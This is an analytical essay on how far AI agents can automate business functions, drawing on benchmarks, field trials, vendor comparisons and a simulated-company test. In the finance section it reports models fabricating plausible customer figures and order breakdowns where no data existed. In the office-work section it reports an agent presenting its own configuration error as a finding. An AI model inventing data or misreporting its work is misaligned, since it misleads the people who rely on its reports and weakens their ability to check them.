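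The experiment tests the division of labour better than it tests specialisation. The agents in a team were general-purpose models with different role instructions but no special training, whereas Drexler's services might have skills that the general model lacks. The budget was also small, averaging 4,800 tokens (several pages of text) per attempt, and teams used much of it on messages to one another. A real business could pay for more tokens, and a sensible manager would not assign three agents to one wall.

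In a smaller experiment on web research, which is relevant to BCG's lead agent, Kim and colleagues mixed stronger and weaker models in the same team. With models from each of the three developers, centralised teams did better when the workers were strong and the orchestrator was weak than the other way round. This gives Shah some support, because it suggests that coordination doesn't always need the most capable system. But these orchestrators started with a question somebody else had written, whereas an AI chief executive would have to decide which questions were worth asking.

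### What language models changed

Drexler published his report shortly before OpenAI announced GPT-2, which Ngo later used as his example of transfer. Drexler wrote, "Generality is a challenge, not a default." He thought it would be surprising if one network design were best at proposing Go moves, identifying faces and translating English into French, and he expected broad ability to come from combining narrow systems.

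Language models reversed that order. The landlord app's founder can ask one model for the survey, the specification, the code and the adverts, though the results are uneven. The forecast will be wrong if the model is good enough at these tasks that building a separate system isn't worth the money, even if the model isn't the best at any of them.

One of Drexler's own examples was a translation model in which a managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few small "expert" networks out of thousands. The experts specialised during training without anyone assigning them a subject. Drexler took this as evidence that complex work favours specialists. It is, but all the specialists were inside one model that its developers had trained as a whole, so specialised skills don't require separate products.

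Drexler's account of how people would use AI has held up better. Most of the business agents that Staufer and colleagues catalogued run on a few families of general models, yet companies often sell them for one function, with limits on what they can access and do. Drexler's definition of a service limits the task but not the system's knowledge, so a general model that answers a landlord's question and stops is a service. The copy that answers questions also has no information from the copy that sets prices unless someone connects them, so the problem of the letting agents remains.

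However, the boundaries are much easier to remove when six copies of one model run the company than when six separately built systems do. Specialised services can therefore reach the market first even though the general ability behind them was developed earlier. The owner could merge the six assistants into one manager in an afternoon, but that manager would have to make decisions that none of the six had been making.

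## How much of each business task AI completes

A business owner needs to know which jobs AI can finish, whether they use six assistants or one AI manager. Researchers and vendors have tested AI on most of a firm's functions, usually with general-purpose models in all-purpose scaffolds such as Codex and Claude Code. The results depend heavily on how they define success. A full completion rate counts only tasks where the system met every requirement, while an average score includes partial credit for unfinished work.

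*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) covers the widest range of professions. Experts submit projects that they have already completed, often over days or weeks. The agent gets a virtual computer with the input files and the software a professional would use. A program then compares the agent's result with the expert's, which the agent can't see.

The current version of Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, v1.1, has 122 public tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads, fully completing 45.9 per cent of them with an average score of 77.4 per cent, so the tasks it did not complete averaged about 58 per cent. Only four tasks separate it from GPT-6 Astra in fourth place, so the ranking matters less than the scores themselves. The table does not yet include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November. Only 19 of the tasks are in business and finance, and others involve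 brain scans or visual effects, so the test is a better measure of professional computer work in general than of the work done by a company's departments.

Progress has been fast. In June, the best agent that Sun and colleagues tested completed fewer than half of the easiest tasks and under 10 per cent of the hardest. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 completed 38.2 per cent of the 147 tasks on the exam's first version, for an estimated $1,340. That is about $24 for each completed task, far less than an expert charges for several days' work, but a company would also have to pay someone to check which tasks were done correctly.

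### Software

Routine programming is closer to full automation than any other function here. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 three times on each of 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a popular framework for building web applications. The model succeeded in 58 of the 63 runs, or 92 per cent. A run cost about $1.20 and typically took five minutes. The model failed one task all three times, but failed only twice in 60 runs on the other 20 tasks.

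The same model does much worse when it has to decide what the code should be. Surge AI, which sells training data and expert labour to AI developers, tests agents on 60 tasks that require a senior engineer's judgement. The agent must choose a system design, notice hidden risks and recognise when working code still shouldn't be released. In Surge AI's *Benchmarks*, Fable 5.1 scores 32.2 per cent, and the leader, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scores 50.6 per cent.

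In the landlord app from the previous section, a model could very probably add a button for uploading photos of leaks. It would be less reliable at detecting that anyone with the link could then see inside a tenant's home.

### Customer support and sales

AI also does well at customer support when the job is to change records according to written rules. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Cao, 2026), from the business software company Salesforce, tested 16 systems on 555 tasks carried out in conversation with a user. To complete a task, a system had to pass every check, which could include taking the right actions in the right order, giving the right answer and leaving other records alone, depending on the task. The best system completed 83.6 per cent of the tasks and the weakest 64.3 per cent.

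Longer rules make the work harder. The best score on Surge AI's test is 52.3 per cent when agents have to follow a 100-page company handbook. A support desk has an advantage over most departments because the system can pass difficult requests to a person. A system that completes 84 per cent of requests would be very useful to a shop if it handed over the other 16 per cent, but much less useful if it answered those wrongly and with the same confidence.

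In sales, average scores are especially far above full completion rates. Rox, a company that sells AI agents for sales teams, tested 49 models on 36 tasks in Revenue Bench, which it published on 3 December under the headline *Leading AI agents fully complete fewer than a third of sales tasks* (2026). Most of the leading models averaged about 85 to 91 per cent but fully completed only about 30 per cent of the tasks, according to EconoTimes in *Rox's Revenue Bench Finds Leading AI Models Fully Complete Only About 30%* (2026). Ten of the 49 models did not fully complete any task.

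Each exercise starts with an informal request. The agent has to work out the details from messages, company policies and a customer database that changes while it works. Models did well at preparing for meetings and forecasting sales. They struggled to follow approval procedures and to judge which deals were likely to close. They completed almost none of the tasks in finding new customers or in revenue operations, the administrative work that supports a sales team.

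Rox scores a task zero if the agent makes a material mistake, such as quoting the wrong price or revealing confidential information. If the averages include those zeros, a model averaging 85 per cent made such mistakes in at most 15 per cent of its tasks, so most of the incomplete work must have had smaller faults. That is better than the headline suggests, though a sales manager would still have to check the work for faults before it reached a customer.

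Rox has a commercial reason to show that general models are not enough. It had just raised $100 million, according to *Rox raises $100 million at $1.3 billion valuation to challenge Salesforce* (Quasim, 2026). Rox's result can still be consistent with Cao's much higher one, because Cao checked each task against a precise list of requirements, while Rox's agents also had to work out what a vague request meant.

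### Finance

AI systems score lower in finance than in support, although finance's many rules and numbers might seem to suit them. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Surge AI's test of corporate finance, banking and investment work with 42.5 per cent. In tax, the leading model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes only 10.8 per cent of attempts, where a pass means meeting at least 95 per cent of the grading criteria.

An example in Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) helps explain the low figure. A client who had moved out of her flat in August 2024 asked whether she should sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly found that either date would let her exclude up to $250,000 of gains from tax. But it didn't mention that the deadline for this exclusion was around the end of August 2027, which she could miss if the sale fell through and she had to start again. A good accountant would have warned her about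 this without being asked.

Turing, another company that sells data to AI developers, tested AI agents on finance and operations tasks in one invented company. Its benchmark, CEO Bench, is unrelated to the similarly named startup simulation mentioned earlier. *Introducing CEO Bench* (Weichsel, 2026) describes the invented company, Cirrus Sleep, as an online seller of sleep products with more than 1,100 files, including accounts, contracts, payroll records and a year of staff messages. Some of the figures conflict, as they do in real companies, so the agent must decide which to trust.

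Six models each attempted 40 department-level tasks once. The best, GPT-5.6 Terra, averaged 41.3 out of 100. No model reached 50 on half of the tasks, and 96 of the 240 attempts scored below 25.

The most worrying errors looked like good work. When Cirrus Sleep had no monthly customer figures, one model invented a smooth series that added up to the correct annual total. Another divided a monthly revenue adjustment among individual orders, with plausible order numbers, although no such breakdown existed. Weichsel calls these failures of trust, not capability, which seems too generous because recognising when a figure doesn't exist is part of an accountant's skill.

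Current models can probably do more than Turing's results from September show. On Surge AI's finance test, Claude Opus 5 scored 23.8 per cent and its successor, Opus 5.5, scored 42.5 per cent.

The scaffold, meaning the software through which an AI model works, can affect results as much as the model itself. Snorkel AI also lists results for MBABench 2.0, in which agents build 101 financial models in spreadsheets. OpenAI's Astra completed 15.8 per cent of them in Codex but 7.9 per cent in ChatGPT. A company that tests only the chatbot may therefore wrongly conclude that the AI model can't do the job.

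### Analysis and office work

The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work and graded the output by the standards it applies to employees. In October, it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65 per cent of the criteria. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) treats this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of that work if an employee had submitted it.

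Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. A company therefore can't assume that a model at the top of such an index is ready to work unsupervised.

Models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. A person could easily set the limit wrong too, but misreading the result is more serious for anyone who wants an AI to run a company, because a manager who similarly mistook a broken checkout page for weak demand might abandon a good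 product.

Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt most of the time, so Hong and colleagues removed that task from the test, and Epoch now partly automates it. Removing such tasks is sensible, but it means the average can stay low while Epoch automates more of its work.

General office work includes filling in forms, updating calendars and moving information between programs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of long computer tasks, at about 40 minutes a task. Snorkel AI's leaderboard for the same test counts only completed workflows, and the top score is 44.3 per cent, by Claude Opus 5. The results shown there don't include GPT-6 Astra, so the gap between the two scores may come from the scoring method, the model or both.

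Both results are far better than those from an older Carnegie Mellon University experiment in which AI agents staffed a simulated company. The best agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fully completed 24 per cent of its tasks, according to TechCentral.ie's *AI fails as autonomous employee in simulated company experiment* (2026). Some agents struggled to save a file as .docx because they didn't recognise it as a Word document.

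Simple mistakes of that kind no longer explain most of the gap. Ethan Mollick, who tried Fable 5.2 before its release, argues in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the model comes close to human experts on most intellectual tasks done at a computer, but still falls well behind them in parts of many tasks. Mollick adds that using a computer is only part of most jobs. A sales manager also has lunch with customers, which none of these tests covers.

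### How errors add up

Most department work takes many steps, and one bad step can spoil the result. If a job has 20 independent steps and each succeeds 95 per cent of the time, all 20 succeed only 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99 per cent a step, the figure is 82 per cent, so a small gain in accuracy can more than double the number of finished jobs.

Checking for errors can achieve much of the same gain without a better model. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each step is right 95 per cent of the time, a checker catches 80 per cent of the errors, and 95 per cent of repairs work. The chance that a step ends up wrong falls from 5 per cent to 1.2 per cent, since 0.05 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.012, and all 20 steps come out right 79 per cent of the time. If the checker catches only half of the errors, all 20 steps come out right 59 per cent of the time.

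Errors are much easier to catch in some business functions than in others. A programmer can run automatic tests in seconds and have the model try again. The invented customer figures at Cirrus Sleep would have passed a check of the annual total, and a second copy of the same model might not have flagged them either. Two departments with equally accurate models could therefore automate very different shares of their work.

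Real errors also aren't independent. In Kryukov and Petrov's test, a second attempt would probably have fixed the two scattered failures, but not the task the model failed all three times. When errors cluster in a few hard tasks, more of the other tasks succeed than the simple calculation predicts, but retrying helps less with the hard ones.

If no automatic check is good enough, a person has to check the work. For example, an analyst might spend five hours on each report without AI. If an AI system wrote the drafts, the analyst might need one hour to check each draft and three more to repair each of the 54 per cent that have faults. The average report would then take 2.6 hours of the analyst's time (1 + 0.54 × 3), so the same staff could produce nearly twice as many reports, but the department still couldn't send one out without an analyst.

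A system can score 90 per cent on average and still leave a business function unautomated. If every report it writes is nine-tenths right, none is ready to send. If nine reports in ten are perfect and the tenth is useless, the average is the same, but the company could automate most of the work, provided it could tell which reports were useless.

### What AI advice does for founders

Researchers have run field experiments to test whether AI makes a business more successful, which tests of single tasks can't show. They give AI help to some entrepreneurs, chosen at random, and compare their results with those of the other entrepreneurs.

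*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early study, followed 640 small-business owners in Kenya for five months. Some could ask a GPT-4 business adviser for help through WhatsApp, while the others received an ordinary business guide. On average, the adviser made no clear difference to revenue and profit. Owners whose businesses were doing well at the start gained 15 to 20 per cent, depending on the draft of the paper, while those doing badly lost 8 to 10 per cent.

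One plausible reason is that an adviser gives both good and bad ideas, and the owner has to choose between them. A shopkeeper who is told to cut prices and advertise more may lose money by doing both, while a better shopkeeper ignores the advice to cut prices. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and current models may give struggling owners fewer bad ideas. But owners still decide which advice to follow, so better models won't necessarily close the gap.

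Start-ups can generally buy the same AI models, so a later trial tested the effect of knowing how to use them. In *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrandt Koning showed some of the 515 start-ups in their trial how other companies had reorganised their work around AI. Those firms found 44 per cent more uses for AI than the comparison group and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. A few big successes can greatly raise average start-up revenue, so the typical firm may have gained much less.

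In both trials, human founders stayed in charge and chose which advice to take and where to use the tools, so the results can't show how an AI founder would do. They suggest that the benefit of an assistant depends a good deal on the person using it, which supports keeping capable people in charge for now.

### Which functions come first

The table gives two of the best current results for each function, one from a test on which AI does relatively well and one from a harder test. The tests use different scoring rules, so small gaps between the rows mean little.

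| Function | Higher result (per cent) | Lower result (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Web application tasks from Kryukov and Petrov: 92 | Senior engineering tasks from Surge AI: 50.6 |
| Support and customer records | Record-keeping tasks from Cao: 83.6 | Tasks with a 100-page handbook from Surge AI: 52.3 |
| Office work | Long computer tasks listed by Snorkel AI: 44.3 | Professional documents and other deliverables listed by Snorkel AI: 21.2 |
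| Finance | Finance assignments from Surge AI: 42.5 | Tax assignments from Surge AI: 10.8 |
| Sales | All sales tasks from Rox: about 30 | Revenue operations tasks listed by Snorkel AI: 18.4 |

AI completes the largest share of tasks in routine software work, followed by support, and a much smaller share in office work, finance and sales. But the difference within a function can be larger than the difference between functions. AI does better at a routine change to a customer's record than at a senior engineer's work, even though software ranks first overall. A company is therefore likely to automate the routine parts of several departments before it automates all of any one.

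The tasks AI completes most fully have a clear instruction, relevant information that is already on the computer, and a result somebody can check quickly. Mistakes in them are also often easy to reverse. A programmer can restore yesterday's code, and a shop can correct an address. In sales, by contrast, Rox points out that information is scattered across emails, calendars and call recordings, and it may take weeks or months to learn whether a new contact will lead to a deal.

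This order fits Drexler's expectation that AI would take over bounded tasks before it managed whole companies. But the systems doing those tasks are mostly general-purpose models, so the order doesn't show that specialised systems are ahead.

The tests also leave out much of what founders do, such as deciding what to make and judging whether anyone will pay for it. Sun and colleagues accept only tasks whose results they can check. They would reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" but accept a request to reproduce an existing game, because a program can compare the copy with the original.

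## Specialised products against general models

A company that wants AI to answer its customers can buy a customer support product or connect a general-purpose model to its own help pages and order records. The product probably runs on a general model too, so the buyer has to judge whether the seller's additions are worth the price. These may include private data, connections to the company's software, a lower cost per task, fewer mistakes, or a promise to pay for mistakes. The buyer also has to guess how soon a better general model will make the additions unnecessary.

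### Petersson's argument

Lukas Petersson argued in *AI founders will learn the bitter lesson* (2025) that specialised products will lose their lead as general models improve. The title refers to a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who observed that AI researchers kept building human knowledge into their systems, gained an early advantage, and then lost it to general methods that used more computing power. Petersson thinks founders are repeating the mistake by adding constraints that make a model reliable enough to sell but that a better model doesn't need.

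A customer support product might sort each message into one of 40 categories and run that category's fixed script. This prevents many mistakes if the model is weak. But a customer who wants to return one item and change the delivery address for another fits two categories, and the script handles only one of the requests. A stronger model that reads the shop's rules could deal with both.

Petersson co-founded Andon Labs, which tests general models as business operators, so he has a professional interest in the general approach. Some investors agree with him. Singh (2025), in *Two Ways to Win in the Post-software Era*, calls building specialist AI tools a trap for founders.

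Lance Martin (2025), a software engineer, takes a middle position. Models in 2023 often failed to use tools reliably, so in 2024 he turned to workflows, in which ordinary code sets the order of the steps. He advises adding the structure that today's models need and removing it later, before it holds back better ones. By this reasoning, constraints are worth building if they are useful enough before they have to be removed.

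### How long the lead has to last

Suppose a specialised system costs $500,000 to build and saves $0.40 per task compared with using a general model directly. A business with 100,000 tasks a month would save $40,000 a month and recover the cost in 12.5 months. If a general model matches the system on price and quality before then, the savings stop and the business loses money on the project. A match after 8.5 months would leave it $160,000 short.

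Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, lost its lead over public models in about that time. *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (Harvey, 2024) reported in August that the company's models significantly outperformed public ones on legal tasks. By May 2025, Harvey (2025) had found seven models that beat the system it first tested. A vendor has little reason to exaggerate such a result. But Harvey had built the newer models into its own software, so the result shows that its model lost its lead, not that the whole product did.

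A saving of $0.40 is also hard to achieve through lower running costs alone. *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026) puts the cost of 10,000 medical cases at $72 with a small specialised model and $110 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With that difference, recovering $500,000 would take about 132 million cases. *Exstill* (2026) cites an estimate that small models are 10 to 30 times cheaper to serve than large ones, but when the large model costs about a cent per case, the saving is at most about a cent.

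Larger savings come from long tasks that need many model calls, or from using less of employees' time. *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (2026) found that on one set of industrial questions, a premium general model had a lower expected total cost than a cheaper open one because it made fewer errors and people spent less time correcting them.

### Customer support

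The strongest reply to Petersson comes from Intercom, a customer service software company that sells an AI agent called Fin. In 2026 Intercom replaced the general model that wrote Fin's answers with its own model, Apex 1.0. *The age of vertical models is here* argues that open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further, are now close behind the best. It also argues that customer service doesn't need all the intelligence of a leading model, so further training on the right examples matters more. Intercom has billions of data points from past conversations that makers of general models don't have.

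Intercom's own figures give this modest support. VentureBeat's *Intercom's new post-trained Fin Apex 1.0 beats GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6* reports that Apex resolved 73.1 per cent of customers' issues without a person, compared with 71.1 per cent for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Intercom also describes a large gaming customer whose resolution rate rose from 68 to 75 per cent, but companies tend to choose favourable examples.

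For a buyer with 100,000 conversations a month, an improvement of two percentage points means 2,000 more resolved issues. If each saves $5 of an employee's time, a $500,000 model would take 50 months to pay for itself. Fin handles over two million conversations a week across all its customers, so the same improvement would save $200,000 a week and repay the $500,000 in two and a half weeks. Intercom must have spent far more than $500,000 on an AI group of 60 people, and its customers keep some of the savings. Even so, this difference in scale explains why a vendor might train its own model when none of its customers would.

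Tunguz, an investor, argues in *Would you choose one software over another* that such gains may be temporary because general models keep improving. Intercom has responded by training new models. Fin now advertises a version with 8.6 per cent more confirmed resolutions than Apex 1.0, and another model for multi-step requests that achieves 15 per cent more than Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic now sells Sonnet 5.5 and several stronger models, so the lead over the best general model may be smaller or gone.

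### Law

General models have caught up on the easier legal work. Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) reports that their scores on its original test rose from 60 per cent in 2024 to 90 per cent. Vals' *VLAIR* (October 2025) compared ChatGPT with three legal products on 200 research questions, and lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product wrote them. ChatGPT's accuracy was 80 per cent, the same as the legal products' average. The legal products scored 6 points higher for citing suitable sources, which Vals attributes to their databases. At least one participant is a Vals customer, and vendors could withdraw before publication, so weak products may be missing.

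Sacra's *Implementation beats model training in legal AI* reports that the legal AI company Harvey increased its annual revenue from $50 million to $150 million in 2025, after losing its model lead and dropping its custom model. It attributes the growth to Harvey's work on fitting AI into Word and law firms' document systems. But a healthcare company's lawyer, interviewed for Sacra's *Enterprise ChatGPT outperforms legal AI*, got little more from legal products than from the company's ChatGPT subscription.

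Harvey has since returned to training models, this time for longer legal tasks. In June 2026, *Training a State-of-the-Art Legal Agent with Harvey*, published by Applied Compute, which sells this kind of training, reported that further training raised the share of grading criteria met by an open model, GLM-5.1, from 85.3 to 91.3 per cent, ahead of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In August, Harvey introduced Tenet, built on a different open model, Kimi K3. According to gmagazine, Tenet fully completed almost twice as many tasks as the original Kimi K3 on Harvey's main test, a gain of 9 percentage points. These figures imply that Tenet still fully completes only about a fifth of the tasks.

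A specialist can therefore regain a lead by moving to harder work once general models master the easier work. Harvey also changed its base model within two months and could keep its test tasks and much of what it had learned about grading. If each new version costs less than the first, the 12.5-month calculation is too pessimistic for a vendor that keeps retraining. It still applies to a company that builds one system and expects it to last.

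### Context, integration and liability

Some of a product's value doesn't depend on having a better model. In the Hacker News discussion of *AI founders will learn the bitter lesson*, the commenter CharlieDigital objected that no model can carry out a company's process without knowing its steps and rules.

*WorkWorlds* (2026) gave agents the same eight tasks twice, once with a whole company's files and once in a smaller environment built for the task. With the whole company's files, agents failed 175 checks because they never found the evidence, compared with 63 in the smaller environment. When they did find it, they passed about equally often, 84.2 and 82.7 per cent of the time respectively. A specialised product that finds the right files could therefore help even a model that reasons well.

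Better models may depend less on a set-up designed for the subject. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that most agents scored 10 to 30 per cent lower in a general set-up than in a specialised one, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 7 per cent lower.

Private data protects a seller of specialised AI only if the buyer can't supply the same data to a general model. A shop owns its order records and can connect them to Claude or ChatGPT as easily as to Fin, Intercom's support agent. Intercom's record of which answers worked across millions of conversations at other companies is much harder to replace. PitchBook's *Clash of the Titans* (2026) describes how Salesforce, Microsoft and SAP put agents inside the software that already holds a company's records. This integration protects a seller less than exclusive data does, because general-model makers are building connections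 to the same software.

Liability could keep specialists in business even if their models were no better than general ones. Legal Cheek reports that lawyers already face disciplinary action for relying on cases that ChatGPT and other tools invented. A supplier that checked every citation and paid for any mistakes would offer protection that a model alone doesn't.

### What companies buy

Spending figures show demand for both kinds of product. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, surveyed 495 American decision-makers for the investment firm Menlo Ventures and estimated spending on AI applications:

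| Kind of product | Spending in 2025 | Multiple of 2024 spending |
|---|---|---|
| For every function, such as ChatGPT Enterprise | $8.4 billion | 5.3 |
| For one department, such as sales | $7.3 billion | 4.1 |
| For one industry, such as healthcare | $3.5 billion | Nearly 3 |

Companies spent more on specialised products in total, but spending on general ones grew faster. Coding tools made up more than half of the departmental spending, and without them companies spent more on general products ($8.4 billion) than on specialised ones ($6.8 billion). Companies bought 76 per cent of their AI applications ready-made, up from 53 per cent a year earlier. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and in several specialised companies, so it could gain whichever kind of product succeeds.

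Large companies also seem to be losing interest in training models themselves. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) surveyed 100 of them for Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI. It found a shift towards applications from outside suppliers and away from fine-tuning (training an existing model further on examples of a task). Start-ups still often fine-tune open models, which fits the difference in volume, since a start-up can sell one tuned model to many customers.

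However, 36 per cent of the largest companies in Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* said they might replace a main AI platform within a year. The system in the payback example needs longer than that to recover its cost.

### The fall in software shares

Both investment firms collected their data before Anthropic made its general agent a more direct rival to business software. On 30 January 2026, it released 11 plug-ins for Claude Cowork, an office agent, covering functions such as sales, finance, law and customer support, according to ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall*. *Claude Cowork plugins trigger a SaaS stock selloff* reports that four days later an index of software and services companies fell 4 per cent and lost more than $285 billion in value. Shares in Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw and the Reuters news agency, fell by nearly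 18 per cent during the day, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026). Financial shares fell on 5 February after another Claude release, as Semafor's *Software stock rout deepens as new Claude tool targets financial work* (2026) reported, and shares in security companies fell later that month.

These falls are evidence of investors' fears rather than customers' behaviour. Thomson Reuters shares had lost nearly half their value over the previous year, so the plug-ins were not the only reason for their decline. Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business* argues that the threat is greater to the company's software for automating legal work than to its legal database.

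Later events support that distinction. By the end of February, Thomson Reuters had used Anthropic's agent-building kit to rework its legal assistant, and its rival LexisNexis had adopted Anthropic's legal plug-in, according to the Law Gazette. Both kept their own databases and used a general AI company's technology for the agent. Anthropic had to specialise to sell to lawyers, and its plug-ins let customers adapt one general tool to narrow fields (Zahn, 2026, *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week*).

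### Selling finished work

The investment firm Sequoia thinks AI companies can avoid competing with general models by selling finished work instead of tools. Sequoia's *Services* gives the example of a business that spends $10,000 a year on QuickBooks, an accounting program, and $120,000 on an accountant. A company that sells an accounting tool risks the next Claude including it, while a company that closes the books for its customers can use the next Claude to do so more cheaply.

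Sequoia distinguishes copilots, which are sold to professionals who take responsibility for the output, from autopilots, whose customers buy the result, much as in Drexler's model of bounded services. It advises founders to start with work that mostly follows rules and that companies already outsource, such as standard confidentiality agreements, because the customer then only has to change suppliers. It expects that autopilots will later use the data they collect to learn work that needs judgement.

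The weakness of this plan is that competition would push prices down. If a supplier charges $60,000 to close the books and a better model cuts its costs from $30,000 to $15,000, its profit rises by half, but only until a rival with the same model charges $40,000. Beliūnas (2026) puts AI spending at $0.03 for every $1 that companies stop spending on people. At that ratio, the business would replace the accountant's $120,000 with $3,600 of AI spending, less than it pays for QuickBooks. A supplier could charge more if it accepted liability or had data that nobody else could get.

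Sequoia has a financial interest in both specialised products and general models. Julien Bek, who wrote the essay, has worked at Sequoia with Rillet and Tacto, two companies the essay names as promising, and the firm has also invested in Anthropic, according to Gondola.

### Which layer is specialising

Specialised products increasingly use general base models. Intercom and Harvey both start with a model that someone else trained for many purposes. Their specialisation comes from what they add, including further training, private test cases, connections to records, and rules about when to ask a person. So Petersson is largely right about the base model and about scripts that make up for its weaknesses, but less so about private data or responsibility for the result.

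Businesses also still use fully specialised models for small, repetitive steps. Fin uses separate ones to identify a customer's language and decide when to bring in a person. In *Best of Both Worlds* (2026), a small model trained to sort survey responses for Walmart scored 96 out of 100, compared with 79 for GPT-3.5, though labelling its training data cost about $11,000. Current general models would probably do much better than GPT-3.5, but a business that sorts millions of responses may still prefer the small model for its speed.

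Running a company offers much less opportunity for this kind of training. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (Breunig, 2025) discusses Mollick's suggestion that agents could learn a company's work from its outputs, without anyone documenting the process, if the company can define quality and supply enough examples. A support desk can do both, but an owner deciding whether to close a product line faces the shortage of data that Ngo described. Any AI that makes that decision will therefore have to rely mostly on general ability.

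## General models in charge of simulated companies

Simulated companies are one way to measure how far that general ability extends. Researchers can give a model a whole business to run, repeat the simulation as often as they like, and lose no real money when the model fails. *CEO-Bench*, by Haozhe Chen, Karthik Narasimhan and Zhuang Liu of Princeton University, has models run a simulated software company for 500 days. In the latest version of the test, the two best models turned $1 million into more than $11 million, but a fixed strategy that used no AI made more.

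### How the simulation works

The model manages NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software by subscription. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the model's score is the cash the company holds after 500 days. If the balance falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run ends. Every decision affects the same bank account, whereas the tasks in Turing's CEO Bench are separate.

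The model has 34 tools. It can set prices and usage limits, buy advertising, pay for product development, add computing capacity, fund customer support and negotiate with large customers. It works by writing and running Python code, and it can search a database of 19 tables that record subscriptions, support requests and every movement of cash. It can take as many steps as it likes in each simulated week, but at the start of the next week the scaffold clears the model's history, leaving only its instructions and a file of notes it has written. The model therefore has to use those notes to resume running the business about 70 times, so the test measures note-keeping as well as judgement.

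The customers belong to 26 groups with different budgets and needs. Each customer has a maximum price and a minimum acceptable quality, which rises with the price. Customers subscribe if the product seems good enough for its price, and cancel on a billing day if no plan seems good enough any more. The model can't see these numbers and has to work them out from sign-ups, cancellations, complaints and posts on a simulated social network. Some groups stay hidden until the model pays for market research.

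The market also changes during the run as the economy goes through cycles and competitors keep raising the quality that customers expect. Competitors can copy much of a general improvement to the product, but find it harder to copy one designed for a single customer group. When Chen and colleagues removed the competitors in a trial with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the job became much easier.

### From spending to revenue

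Each day, NovaMind's cash rises by the subscription payments due and the income from adverts shown inside the product. It falls by what the company spends on computing capacity, its customers' computing use, support, product development, advertising and research. Most of the costs come out as soon as the model commits the money, while the income depends on what customers think weeks later.

An advertising campaign shows how this works. The figures below are invented, but the steps are the simulator's.

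1. The model spends $7,000 in a week on LinkedIn adverts for one customer group, and cash falls by $7,000.
2. The adverts attract prospective customers. Their expected number depends on how well LinkedIn works for that group, multiplied by the company's reputation, the share of the market still available, the season and the state of the economy. If LinkedIn brings in four people per $100 and the multipliers come to 0.75, the campaign attracts about 210 people.
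3. Of these, 140 find the product good enough for the price and take a $25 plan, which is worth $3,500 a month.
4. The new customers use the product. If total usage reaches 1,200 units a day and the company has capacity for 1,000, it is overloaded by 0.2 (1,200 ÷ 1,000 − 1). Quality falls for everybody, and outages become more likely.
5. Satisfaction drops gradually, because customers remember earlier days too. On the next billing day some of them cancel. That damages the company's reputation, which is one of the multipliers in step 2, so the next campaign attracts fewer people.

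Leaving other costs aside, the campaign needs two monthly payments to break even. If half of the customers cancel after the first payment, the company collects $3,500 and then $1,750, and is still $1,750 short. A manager who looked only at the advertising figures would blame LinkedIn, although the mistake was buying too little capacity.

GPT-5.5's best run in the first version of the test followed this pattern on a larger scale. The company's cash fell from $1 million to about $430,000 by day 30, then grew to $21.3 million by the end.

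### Two sets of results

The results changed greatly between versions. In the revised one, Claude Fable 5's best run ended with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol's with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8's with $2.4 million. Every other model's best run ended below the $1 million it started with. The baseline, a fixed, hand-written strategy that uses no language model, made $15.8 million.

By June 2026, three models had beaten that baseline, according to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*. The table gives the main June results. The Fable 5 results come from *AI老板500天模拟经营* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

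| Model, June version | Best final cash | Runs that went bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $47.1 million | 0 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $27.8 million | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $21.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $390,000 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $98,000 | 1 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $70,000 | 2 of 3 |
| GLM 5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20 | $0 | 3 of 3 each |

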